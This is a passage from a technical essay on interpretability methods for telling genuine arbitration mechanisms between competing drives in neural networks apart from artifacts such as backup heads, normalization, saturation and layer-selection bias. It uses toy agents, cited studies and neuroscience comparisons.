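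The choice of reference run also affects how researchers divide up a single change. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a vector at one of ten token positions and asked models to name the position or answer "none". They split each change in attention score into two terms:

change in score ∝ (change in key × new query) + (old key × change in query).

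The first term includes the interaction, as they note. The split would be just as exact with the old query in the first term and the new key in the second, but the second term would then include the interaction. Removing the first term lowered the models' accuracy more than removing the second, and a similar split between values and attention weights gave the same result. Some of that difference could come from which term includes the interaction.

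### When the drops overlap

Freezing either branch of the first gated neuron removes its whole interaction of 2, because both freezes disable the same multiplication. Adding the two drops gives 4, which counts the same interaction twice. An experimenter should therefore treat the gate and content as two inputs to one operation.

Separate operations can overlap as well. A head might combine the two influences and pass the result to an MLP, whose gate changes it further. To detect this, the experimenter has to freeze the operations together as well as separately. Here is an invented example:

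| Frozen at baseline | Remaining interaction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.2 |
| Attention pattern | −0.5 |
| MLP gate | −0.4 |
| Both | −0.1 |

Freezing the attention pattern alone reduces the interaction by 0.7, and freezing the gate alone reduces it by 0.8. Freezing both reduces it by 1.1, less than the sum of 1.5, because 0.4 of the interaction depends on both operations and freezing either one removes it. Of the rest, 0.3 depends only on the attention pattern, 0.4 only on the gate, and 0.1 on neither.

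If the joint drop is larger than the sum of the separate drops, each operation may be able to create much of the interaction without the other. Testing every combination of an attention pattern, a gate and two normalizations takes 16 sets of four runs, or 64 runs per prompt.

The interaction can also drop because freezing blocked an intervention. Suppose a gate is closed at baseline and each intervention needs it open to reach a later layer. Freezing the gate closed removes the interaction, even if the two influences meet in that later layer. It also removes the single effects, so the experimenter should report them alongside the interaction. The experimenter can also repeat the test with the gate held at its value from the run with both interventions. If the interaction remains with the gate held open, some other operation combines the influences.

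Freezing is already common in experiments with one intervention. In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026), freezing the attention scores in every layer at their unsteered values changed the effect of a steering vector by only 8.83% on average, compared with 64% for freezing the value vectors.

This suggests that the vector worked mainly by changing what heads copied. But the experiment used one steering vector at a time, so the result concerns routing and doesn't yet show how two vectors interact. Two vectors that barely affect attention separately could still change it together, for instance if one altered the queries and the other altered the keys. Testing this would require freezing the attention patterns in all four runs.

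### From multiplication to arbitration

Gating requires multiplying two signals, or a switch that has the same effect. If the charging and delivery drives contributed separately to a sum, strengthening delivery would not change how much a given charging signal affected the robot. In a product, it would, because the size of one signal determines the effect of the other.

A gated MLP multiplies two signals in every neuron, whatever the task, so almost any pair of steering vectors will produce some nonzero product terms. The language models that calculated with months also had to combine their inputs, but no drives were competing. A product takes part in arbitration only if the gate depends on the strength of one drive and the content carries the influence of a competing one. A freezing test can identify the multiplication, but not what the two signals represent.

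A component can also look like a gate without multiplying anything. Zou and colleagues found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers of each model that affected whether it reported a position, and one or two later "router heads" that affected which position it named. In one test, they injected the vector at two different positions in separate runs. They then patched the gate heads' outputs from one run and the router heads' outputs from the other into a third run with no injection. The models named the injection position from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the one from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%. Restoring the gate heads' normal outputs suppressed position reports, even when the router heads still had outputs from a run with an injection.

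Addition could produce this pattern, even though it looks like gating. Suppose the logit for "none" is normally 3 higher than the logit for the correct position, and the injection reduces that gap by 2 through the gate heads and by 2 through the router heads. The model then names the position only when both groups carry the injected signal, although their effects on the logits add. Zou and colleagues measured how often each answer ranked first, which can't distinguish the two explanations. Repeating their four combinations with the logit difference as the outcome, and the final normalization frozen, would show whether the gate heads change the router heads' effect or only add to it.

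## When does the test point to the wrong layer?

Path patching and freezing can find an operation that an interaction depends on. But the experimenter runs both methods with the interventions in place, and the operation may do nothing in the unmodified network. The experimenter could then mistake a reaction to the interventions for part of the network's normal computation.

### Preemption and backups

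In the example of the two rocks, either Suzy's or Billy's would break the bottle alone. Philosophers of causation often add that Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, and that Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. In this case, which they call preemption, Suzy's throw broke the bottle even though it would have broken without her throw.

Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Intervention A stops Suzy from throwing, B stops Billy, and Y is 1 if the bottle breaks. A four-run test with neither intervention, A alone, B alone and both gives Y = 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the interaction is −1. Swapping Suzy and Billy would give the same four numbers, so you can't tell from them whose rock broke the bottle.

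On the John-and-Mary task, the name movers in GPT-2 small have backups, as Suzy does. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their original outputs after this removal lowered the logit difference by another 0.57.

A backup creates an interaction between two interventions, A and B, only when B changes how much the backup compensates for A. If it compensates by the same amount with and without B, its response cancels in the four-run formula. Suppose A ablates a robot's charging component, which adds 2 to the logit difference, and B ablates its delivery component, which adds 1. A backup in layer 16 raises the total to 2 whenever it is below 2.

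| Run | Charging | Delivery | Backup | Logit difference | With the backup held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B alone | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 + 3 = 1, and the layerwise tests would place it in layer 16. But the backup responds only to a low total. It doesn't compare the two drives, and it is inactive in the unmodified robot.

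### Pinning witnesses

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan et al.) borrows a solution from the causation literature. The experimenter holds a variable downstream of the cause, called a witness, at its value from the original run. In that run, Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed, the bottle survives whenever Suzy doesn't throw. The four outcomes become 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the interaction disappears.

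For a set of components M and a set of witnesses W, with a and a′ as the clean and corrupted prompts, the effect of noising M becomes

witnessed NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a)).

Experimenters rarely know in advance which components to pin, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average this effect over many sampled sets of witnesses. In GPT-2 small, averaging moved the name movers back above their backups, 1.16 to 0.60.

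Pinning is a freezing test on whole components in a four-run design. The experimenter holds some of the components above both interventions at their baseline outputs in all four runs, then repeats this with different sets to see which components the interaction depends on. In the robot above, pinning the backup removes the interaction and raises the measured effect of ablating the charging component from 1 to its full value of 2.

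Pinning alone can't distinguish a backup from a gate, because holding the gating robot's gate at baseline also removes the interaction. A second test is to strengthen both drives instead of ablating them. The total then never falls below 2, so the backup stays inactive and the effects add. In the gating robot, however, strengthening both drives produced the interaction of −1.5. An interaction that appears only under ablation is therefore more likely to be compensation than arbitration.

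### A learned search over sets

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also built JuntaLearner, a method that searches for heads that matter as a group. Each head has a trainable score. At every step, the method draws several sets of heads, favouring heads with high scores, measures the NIE of each set, and adjusts the scores to favour heads in the sets with larger effects. On GPT-2 small, the sets start with 20 heads and shrink to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1. A large set can include both a primary head and its backup, and the smaller sets help separate useful heads from those that merely shared a set with them.

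The experiments tested the method on five tasks in each of three models. In the table, necessity is the share of task performance lost after patching the chosen heads, and faithfulness is the share that remains after patching all the other heads. Specificity is necessity minus the average damage to the model's other tasks. The scores give extra weight to small circuits, and the best possible score is 1.

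| Method | Necessity | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Ranking heads by their separate NIEs | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution (another learned method) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG (a gradient approximation) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, the search barely improves on scoring heads one at a time, the approach it was meant to correct. The tuned version does better, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose its settings using the same scores they report, which gives it an advantage. The search saves time on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head. It was slower on the two smaller models.

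The experiments give less support to pinning. None of the three default settings pins any witnesses. The researchers estimate that pinning every eligible head lowers all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, while on Qwen3-1.7B it raises specificity but lowers the other two. One reason may be that the necessity test lets backups respond freely, which penalizes a circuit chosen while they were pinned. Pinning a suspected backup to check a known interaction is a simpler task, and the reversed ranking in GPT-2 is better evidence for that use.

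### Backup or counterweight?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that compensate during self-repair were active all along, although researchers often describe them as dormant backups that switch on. They call a component that constantly opposes another a counterweight. Removing the component it opposes also removes the opposition, which can look like a backup switching on.

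Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for slightly over half of the total effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from their values on one statement to their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how the contributions of 81 later units, such as neurons and parts of attention heads, changed. Of these units, 68 had a reliable linear response, 52 in the opposite direction to the core neurons and 16 in the same direction. Lines fitted at three steps predicted the responses at two intermediate steps with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. A dormant backup's contribution would instead stay flat until the signal fell below some threshold.

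Even a linear counterweight can create an interaction between two ablations. Suppose a component writes 2 and its counterweight writes minus half of whatever the component writes, so Y is 2 − 1 = 1. Ablating the component gives 0, ablating the counterweight gives 2, and ablating both gives 0. The interaction is 0 − 0 − 2 + 1 = −1.

To check for this, the experimenter can replace each ablation with an addition of the same size, here −2 to the component's output and +1 to the counterweight's. The single runs still give 0 and 2, but the double run gives 1, so the interaction is zero. The same check leaves the backup robot's interaction at 1, because a threshold causes it.

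Ahmad and colleagues mainly studied this one task, and they chose units that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. On the John-and-Mary task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the linear pattern, so other kinds of self-repair are possible. In models with two core neurons, small changes to both also moved the later units by more than the sum of the movements each change caused alone. A linear response to one intervention therefore doesn't guarantee that the effects of two interventions will add.

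### Additive effects without the expected content

In a single-author preprint, Yavuz measured the effects of all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 neurons. For the capital-city questions in Qwen3-0.6B, adding the neurons' separate effects predicted the subsets' effects almost perfectly (R² = 0.99, slope = 1.00). No pair's interaction exceeded the threshold, and the effects carried over to rephrased questions. Yet this group's signal was nearly constant and showed no sign of containing information about the particular city.

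The fact that two effects add cleanly is not evidence that either intervention acts on the intended drive. Repeating the four runs with activations from other prompts of the same kind, instead of zeros, can help check this. If the effects disappear, the original interventions were probably removing a general signal.

Yavuz also tested two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and patched in their activations from a question that asked only for the intermediate answer. Across three small models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching random neurons never did.

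These are the groups whose combined effects were about a fifth smaller than the sum of their neurons' individual effects, although few pairs interacted detectably. Additive models still fit well, with R² between 0.84 and 0.90. Yavuz selected the groups by individual effects, which can miss neurons that matter only in combination, so interacting pairs may be more common among neurons in general.

In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. This resembles preemption, but it can happen without any backup. Suppose the logit difference starts at 3 and intervening on either subset lowers it by 4. The difference is then −1 after either intervention alone and −5 after both, so the effects add exactly. If we instead record only whether the answer flipped, the values are 0 with no intervention and 1 after either or both, which gives an interaction of −1.

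The results fit this explanation. Separate flipping subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the initial logit difference was below 4, but in only 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, so this evidence is only suggestive. An experimenter who finds redundancy in the final answers should check whether it also appears in the logit difference.

### Activations the network never produces

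The double run, like an additive forecast, can contain activations outside the network's normal range, even if A and B each stay within that range. In a simple example from Grant and colleagues, the normal activations fill a disc. If two perpendicular moves from the centre each reach the edge, combining them ends outside the disc, at 1.41 times its radius.

The pathways that Liu and Chen planted show how such a combination could mislead an experimenter. The simplest is a neuron whose threshold is just above the highest input it receives on any of the test prompts, so it never fires in normal runs. If A and B each raise its input, but only both together raise it above the threshold, the neuron fires only in the double run. The interaction then starts in that neuron's layer, although the network never normally uses the neuron on those prompts.

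Optimized interventions are especially likely to work through such pathways. Liu and Chen trained an intervention to change a model's choice between "he" and "she" while the planted pathways were present. For the three types of pathway that push individual neurons outside their normal ranges, 81% to 100% of the intervention's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways. Steering vectors trained to produce a behaviour therefore need particular care.

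Liu and Chen's range check also works here if the experimenter limits each later neuron in all four runs to its range on unmodified prompts. A large change in the interaction is a warning but not proof, because the limits can also create an interaction by capping a neuron whose responses to the two interventions would otherwise have added together.

This check often misses abnormal combinations, so Liu and Chen tried moving each layer's activity toward similar normal activations before applying the limits. This raised the score on these cases to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models (guessing scores 0.5). But on the "he" or "she" task, the score was only 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.57 in GPT-2. Where possible, the experimenter should also look for prompts that activate both drives without any intervention, and see whether the same component responds.

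### Doses that saturate a layer

Many components have a limit on how strongly they can respond. An attention weight, for example, can't exceed 1. Suppose a component adds its inputs but can't output more than 3. If A and B each supply 3, the outputs with neither, A alone, B alone and both are 0, 3, 3 and 3, so the interaction is −3. At half the dose, the outputs are 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 3, and the interaction is zero. An experimenter who tests only the higher dose would find an interaction at a component that adds its inputs within its normal range.

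Zero ablation can be a surprisingly strong intervention. Ahmad and colleagues use a scale on which +1 is a neuron's value on the current prompt and −1 is its value on the matching prompt with the opposite answer. If those values are 6 and 2, zero falls at −2 on this scale. If they are 6 and 5, zero falls at −11. In their experiments, responses levelled off beyond −1. Differences in intervention strength may help explain why Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varied so much between tokens, sometimes exceeding the original loss.

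The same setting can also give different doses at different layers. In a 2-billion-parameter model studied in *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the typical length of the residual stream vector was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. Steering strength scaled with this length, so the same coefficient made steering about 2.5 times as strong at layer 24, and the text became incoherent. This difference alone could produce a larger interaction at layer 24. It is safer to choose doses so that each intervention, applied alone, has the same effect at every layer.

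The experimenter should also plot each intervention's effect against its dose. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes a steering curve with a single slope only if a straight line fits it with an R² of at least 0.90. This filter is useful but can miss saturation at the top of the range. Effects of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4 at doses of 1 to 5 have an R² of 0.94, even though the last increase in dose had no effect. If A and B push a component in the same direction, the component receives both pushes in the double run, so each intervention's effect should also be roughly linear up to about twice the planned dose.

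### Choosing the layer on the test data

An experimenter who tests 32 layers and reports the one with the strongest result will often report an interaction even if there is none. If each test has a 5% false-positive rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%. Neighbouring layers share much of their activity, which lowers this figure but doesn't remove the problem.

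One correction compares the best layer's result with the best result that chance would produce across layers. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) applied it when searching 32 layers for information about people's demographic identity. The method flips the signs of randomly chosen results, using the same flips at every layer, and records the largest test statistic across layers. It repeats this many times, and a layer passes only if its real statistic exceeds nearly all of the recorded maxima.

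In three of the paper's comparisons, the layer with the largest average shift failed this test while a layer with a smaller, steadier shift passed. For race and religion, shifts of 0.0030 at layer 7 and 0.0026 at layer 10 failed, but a shift of 0.0010 at layer 1 passed. The researchers still treat the layer-1 result with caution because they had first noticed that layer in the same data.

A simpler safeguard is to choose the layer on one set of data and test it on another. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) divided 2,116 questions into 202 for development, 298 for checking the procedure and 1,616 for the final test. It chose the layer on the development questions, using a measure of how the model represented the information and no intervention results, and kept that layer fixed for the final test. In a four-run study, the experimenter could choose a layer on one set of prompts, then test on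 new prompts whether an additive-forecast replacement at that layer removes the interaction. Variants of one prompt should stay in the same set, or the new prompts won't be an independent test.

The experimenter should still show the results for every layer. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) used validation data to choose layer 19 of a Qwen model and fixed that choice before testing. Its curve across all layers was high from about layer 16 to layer 23. If an interaction had a similar curve, the experimenter would have good reason to report the whole range rather than just layer 19.

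## What evidence would show a genuine arbitration mechanism?

An interaction that appears at the same layers on new prompts can still come from a backup head or a calculation the task requires. Calling it arbitration is a stronger claim, so arbitration needs to be defined in a way that lets an experiment disprove the claim.

An arbitration mechanism is a component, or a variable spread across several components, whose value depends on the strengths of two competing drives and sets how much each drive controls the output. It must do this on ordinary inputs, with no interventions in place. A component that responds only to the total amount of activity does not qualify.

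This leaves out some mechanisms that people might reasonably call arbitration. Suppose a low battery switches the delivery robot from delivering to charging. The switch settles the conflict, but it depends on the battery level, not on the strength of either drive. Strengthening the two drives would produce no interaction at the switch, so the four-run comparison would miss it.

### Two agents with the same outputs

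Two toy agents show what the definition requires. Intervention A strengthens each agent's charging drive, and intervention B strengthens its delivery drive. Both drives push the agent to the right.

Agent N (for normalization) has the same vectors as the earlier example. Its final vector is (0, 0, 3) at baseline. A adds (4, 0, 0) to it, and B adds (0, 4, 0). The output is the sum of the first two coordinates divided by the vector's length.

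Agent G (for gate) has no normalization. It computes

output = a + b(1 − 0.548a),

where a is the strength of the charging drive and b is the strength of the delivery drive. Each is 0 at baseline and 0.8 after its intervention. In the double run, the gate lets through 1 − 0.548 × 0.8, or about 56%, of the delivery drive, so the output is 0.8 + 0.449 = 1.249.

Both agents give 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.249, so both have an interaction of −0.351. But in the double run, N's drives contribute 0.625 each, while G's contribute 0.8 and 0.449. Three tests separate the agents:

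| Test | Agent N | Agent G |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the vector's length at 3 | Outputs 0, 1.333, 1.333, 2.667; interaction 0 | No length to freeze; interaction still −0.351 |
| Add an unrelated vector of length 4 to the run with A | Output falls from 0.8 to 0.625 | Output stays at 0.8 |
| Remove the gate | No gate to remove | Outputs 0, 0.8, 0.8, 1.6; interaction 0 |

The unrelated vector points in a fourth direction that has no effect on the output. In Agent N, it increases the length from 5 to 6.403, as B does, and so weakens the charging drive by the same amount.

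One test isn't enough to identify a gate. Suppose the experimenter freezes N's length at 5, its value in both single runs, instead of at 3. The outputs become 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.6, the same as G's without its gate. On that test alone, N's division would look like a gate, but the test with the unrelated vector would still show that it isn't one.

Changing the strength of the interventions also distinguishes these two agents. When both interventions are doubled, N gives 0.936, 0.936 and 1.367, while G gives 1.6, 1.6 and 1.797. This test is less useful in a real network, where the signals that feed a gate can level off too.

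### Seven criteria

Real networks need more tests than the toy agents, because an experimenter doesn't know in advance what the gate is or whether the network normally uses it. These criteria run roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

| Criterion | Result that would refute it | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| The interaction survives in the logit difference with the final scale frozen | It disappears, and no earlier layer has lengthened the final vector | The interaction begins before the output stage |
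| The gate responds to the drives themselves | Unrelated changes of the same size affect it just as much | The gate is specific to these drives |
| Removing the gate is selective | The interaction stays, or the single effects disappear with it | The interaction depends on this gate |
| Setting the gate changes which drive wins, with both drives held fixed | The choice never changes, or the edit favours one action wherever the goals are | The gate can settle a conflict |
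| The gate works on ordinary inputs | Its value doesn't follow the drives, or removing it changes no choices | The agent uses the gate |
| The result generalizes | The gate has no effect on conflicts that played no part in finding it | The gate serves the drives, not one set of inputs |
| The weights explain the gate | Its inputs don't come from the drives, or its connections have the wrong sign | The account of how it works is right |

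Backup heads and ordinary gated MLPs can both survive a frozen final scale, so passing that test says little about drives.

Strictly, Agent G passes only half of the next test. Its gate responds to charging but not to delivery, so charging suppresses delivery but not the reverse. A full arbitration mechanism would respond to both, which the experimenter can check by changing one drive at a time and recording the gate's value. The experimenter can't determine this from the output alone, because the formula for charging suppressing delivery, a + b(1 − 0.548a), equals the formula for delivery suppressing charging, b + a(1 − 0.548b).

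To remove the gate's effect selectively, the experimenter should hold the gate at its baseline value, because deleting the component could block the delivery drive altogether. If both drives are already active at baseline, the effect of A alone includes some suppression of delivery, so holding the gate fixed should change that effect a little without eliminating it.

### Does the gate decide who wins?

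The experimenter can see which drive wins only at a junction where the drives push the agent in opposite directions. Suppose the charger is to the right and the customer is to the left. Agent G's logit difference for turning right is then a − b(1 − 0.548a). With a = 0.8 and b = 1.2, it is 0.126, and the agent turns right. If the experimenter holds the gate fully open, the logit difference becomes 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and the agent turns left, although neither drive has changed.

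Agent N's divisor can't do this, because it weakens both drives by the same factor and so leaves the stronger one ahead.

An edit might also change the choice just by pushing the agent left. To check, the experimenter can swap the charger and the customer and make the same edit. If the edit makes the agent favour delivery, the agent should now turn right. Shih and colleagues ran a similar check on their model that follows a sequence of moves. When they kept the edited hidden bit the same and changed the next move, the model's prediction usually changed to match. Predictions that fitted the actual move outnumbered those that fitted the alternative by 57 percentage points in one version of the task and 68 in the other.

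A signal that predicts which instruction wins may not cause that outcome. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models conflicting system and user instructions, such as one to answer in JSON and the other to answer in plain text. A linear classifier using Llama-3.1-8B's activations predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% balanced accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier using only the type of conflict and the wording style.

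They then tried to steer the model toward the system instruction on four conflicts. Without steering, it followed that instruction in 13.2% of coherent responses. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this to 15.6%, while adding the average of four directions, one from each conflict, raised it to 53.0%. The averaged direction still doesn't meet the criterion, because it might strengthen the system instruction's own influence instead of changing a gate that weighs the two instructions.

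### Does the agent use it, and where?

When Shih and colleagues shortened their very long function vectors to the length of the model's natural change, the vectors kept only 1% to 2% of their effect. An interaction between two vectors that occurs only at unnatural lengths is poor evidence of anything the model does without intervention.

To test whether the agent uses the gate when it isn't being steered, the experimenter can vary the drives through the inputs, for instance by moving the charger closer. The gate's value should change with the drives, and holding it fixed should change some of the agent's choices. A gate that stays open at every ordinary junction would fail this test, even if it responds well to steering.

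The experimenter should also set aside some junctions before looking for the gate. New conflicts between charging and delivery are enough for a claim about those two drives, but a claim about a general arbitration mechanism also requires conflicts between other pairs of drives. In the instruction study, the steering tests covered one model and four of the 41 conflicts. Directions from single conflicts produced 11% to 26% compliance at a strength where their average produced 39.5%.

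A network's weights are evidence against a proposed account of arbitration only if they contradict it, because a network can contain an arbitration mechanism that nobody can yet read from its weights.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) gives an example of a readable account. It examines a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network stores its plans in sets of activations called path channels. For example, high activity at a square in a "box down" channel means that the network plans to push a box down from that square.

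When a box has two possible routes, their directions compete at the same square. The weights subtract each direction's activity from the others, and a sigmoid then leaves only the strongest active. Channels for moves much later in the plan are not part of this competition, so the network can retain those moves.

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes for a box. The network's plan for one route was slightly stronger and soon suppressed its plan for the other. When they set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both plans stayed active. They also found the same competitive pattern in the weights of four other separately trained networks. This is good evidence about how the network selects a route, though they tested zeroing the weights on just one specially built level.

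### What standard does neuroscience use?

Neuroscientists face a similar problem in explaining how the brain chooses between two ways of controlling behaviour. A model-based controller predicts the consequences of each action, while a model-free controller relies on habits learned from past rewards. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and striatal systems for behavioural control* proposes that the two compete based on their uncertainty, and that the one judged more accurate dominates.

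A genuine arbitration mechanism responds to how reliable each controller is, not to how strongly that controller favours an action. Two interventions that strengthen a network's drives might therefore not affect the mechanism. To find one, an experimenter would have to change how reliable the drives' predictions have been.

Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, used brain scans to look for these reliability signals and found prefrontal regions whose activity followed the reliability of both controllers and the result of comparing them. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* reports the two reliability signals again in one of these regions, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex. However, the region's activity most closely followed the reliability of whichever controller was more reliable.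 That signal alone couldn't set the balance between the controllers, because it can have the same value whichever one is more reliable.

There is also some evidence of generalization across tasks. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* studied how people weigh advice against their own experience and found arbitration-related activity that overlapped with the area Lee and colleagues had identified. The overlap is consistent with a shared mechanism, but one area on a scan contains many neurons, and the two tasks may use different ones.

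Brain scans can't establish that a region exerts control. Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) used magnetic stimulation to disrupt the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and people relied more on model-free control (*Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*). A follow-up, *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (2014), tried to strengthen model-based control by applying a weak electric current to the same area in 22 adults, but found no effect on either controller. The researchers estimated their chance of detecting a real effect at 60% or more, so they could easily have missed one.

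The magnetic stimulation result could have occurred without an arbitration mechanism. The stimulation might have weakened the model-based controller, which would have shifted the balance in the same direction. The same ambiguity affects ablations in a network. If the robot stops delivering after an ablation, the experimenter may have damaged the delivery drive rather than the gate.

Woo, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty*, tried to separate these possibilities in monkeys. On each trial, a monkey chose between two pictures, one on each side of a screen. In "What" blocks, one picture was rewarded more often, wherever it appeared. In "Where" blocks, one side was rewarded more often, whichever picture appeared there. The better option changed partway through each block of 80 trials.

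One task contained only What blocks. The other mixed both types without telling the monkeys which was which, so they had to work out whether to follow the pictures or the sides. Some monkeys had lesions in the amygdala and others in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning the value of objects. The table shows the estimated change in the probability of choosing the better option, compared with monkeys that had no lesions:

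| Lesion | What-only task | Mixed task, What blocks | Mixed task, Where blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amygdala | −0.172 | −0.105 | −0.070 |
| Ventral striatum | −0.096 | −0.209 | −0.037 (not significant) |

The striatal lesions mainly harmed learning about pictures, as if they had weakened one controller. The amygdala lesions caused significant harm in both kinds of block. Woo and colleagues concluded from these results, and from models fitted to the monkeys' choices, that the amygdala helps adjust the balance between the two kinds of learning.

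This design is better than a single lesion because it compares damage to the suspected arbitration mechanism with damage to one of the controllers. The evidence is still modest, since only four monkeys had amygdala lesions and three had striatal lesions, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in the Where blocks. The amygdala probably also contributes to learning about pictures, so its lesions may have damaged a controller as well.

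Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, found that a signal in the ventral striatum reflected both model-based and model-free predictions, in about the proportions that best explained people's choices. They had expected it to reflect only model-free predictions, and concluded that the result challenges the idea of a separate model-free learner. An experimenter working on a network should likewise check that each supposed drive can change without the other before looking for a gate between them.

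### Isn't division a kind of selection?

Neuroscientists often describe normalization as a way for stimuli to compete, so it may seem unfair to say that Agent N has no arbitration mechanism. In the visual cortex, a neuron may respond strongly to stripes at one angle. *Effect of Cross-Orientation Normalization on Different Neural Measures* describes how perpendicular stripes on top of them suppress that response, even though they produce little or no response alone. A common explanation is that each neuron's response is its own input divided by the activity of a larger pool:

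response = Dⁿ ÷ (σⁿ + sum of every Dⁿ in the pool),

where D is a neuron's input and σ and n are constants. Suppose n is 2 and σ is 10, and two neurons respond to two stimuli with contrasts of 12 and 50.

| Stimulus | Response when shown alone | Response when shown together |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast 12 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Contrast 50 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The response to the weaker stimulus falls by over 90%, while the response to the stronger one barely changes. Real neurons can behave like this. *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* describes recordings from monkeys in which the response to several stimuli often followed a winner-take-all rule, as the normalization model predicts.

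But the division reduces both responses by the same factor. When the stimuli appear together, the responses differ by a factor of about 17, which is (50 ÷ 12)² and doesn't depend on the divisor. To turn this difference into a choice, a later stage has to ignore small responses, for example with a threshold of 0.1. Layers after a normalization in the middle of a network could apply such a threshold, so that normalization could be part of an arbitration mechanism. Nothing after a language model's final normalization can supply this kind of threshold.

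Some cortical normalization may also depend on content. According to *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses*, models typically assume that normalization strength depends only on a stimulus's contrast, which would make it similar to Agent N's. But *Normalization governs attentional modulation within human visual cortex* describes evidence that similar features normalize each other more than dissimilar ones. *Perceptual resolution of ambiguity* uses this kind of normalization to explain which of two possible images a person sees. A network that normalized this way could pass the unrelated-vector test. The objection is right about normalization in general, but it doesn't hold for Agent N, whose divisor responds equally to all vectors of the same length and can't change the winner.

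### Could arbitration be spread over many layers?

The definition allows for a mechanism with many parts, which a search for one gate could miss. In one version of Shih and colleagues' task, blocking a single attention link removed 94% of the hidden bit's effect on the next prediction. In the other, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, but the four links described earlier together accounted for 68.7%. The hidden bit needed only one or two directions in the residual stream in both versions, so a simple variable can act through a widely spread set of components.

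A claim about a spread-out mechanism can become impossible to refute, because freezing enough of the network removes any interaction. An experimenter who keeps adding components will always find a set that works. The single effects therefore have to survive when the whole set is frozen, and freezing random sets of the same size should reduce the interaction much less. The experimenter also has to choose the set, like the layer, before the final test, as Shih and colleagues did with their four links.

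### Gates without drives, and drives without gates

The Sokoban network shows that a gate can select between options without any conflict between drives. The network was rewarded for one task, and the competing plans were two routes for the same box. Its selection mechanism passes the removal test and can be explained from the weights, but neither result is evidence of two drives.

Evidence for the drives has to come from elsewhere. For the delivery robot, moving the customer should change the direction the delivery drive pushes, and moving the charger should do the same for the charging drive. If both drives competed through route plans, machinery like the Sokoban network's could become an arbitration mechanism. The experimenter would have to show that the strength of each plan reflects the strength of the drive behind it.

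An agent can also have competing drives without an arbitration mechanism. Suppose a robot's drive to charge adds 2 to the logit for turning right, and its drive to deliver adds 3 to the logit for turning left. The robot turns left, which settles the conflict, but no component has changed how much influence either drive has. An interaction of zero would be evidence against an arbitration mechanism here, but not against the existence of the drives.

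Woo and colleagues drew the same distinction in their models of the monkeys' choices. Each combined model had one system that learned about pictures and another that learned about sides. The simplest added the two systems' signals with a fixed weight. Others changed the weight on every trial according to how reliable each system seemed, and a model of this kind best fitted the choices of monkeys without lesions.

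An experimenter could predict from the single effects that raising charging's contribution from 2 to 4 makes the additive robot turn right. With an arbitration mechanism, the same change could also reduce delivery's contribution, and the single effects wouldn't show by how much.

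## What do studies of conflicting information in language models show?

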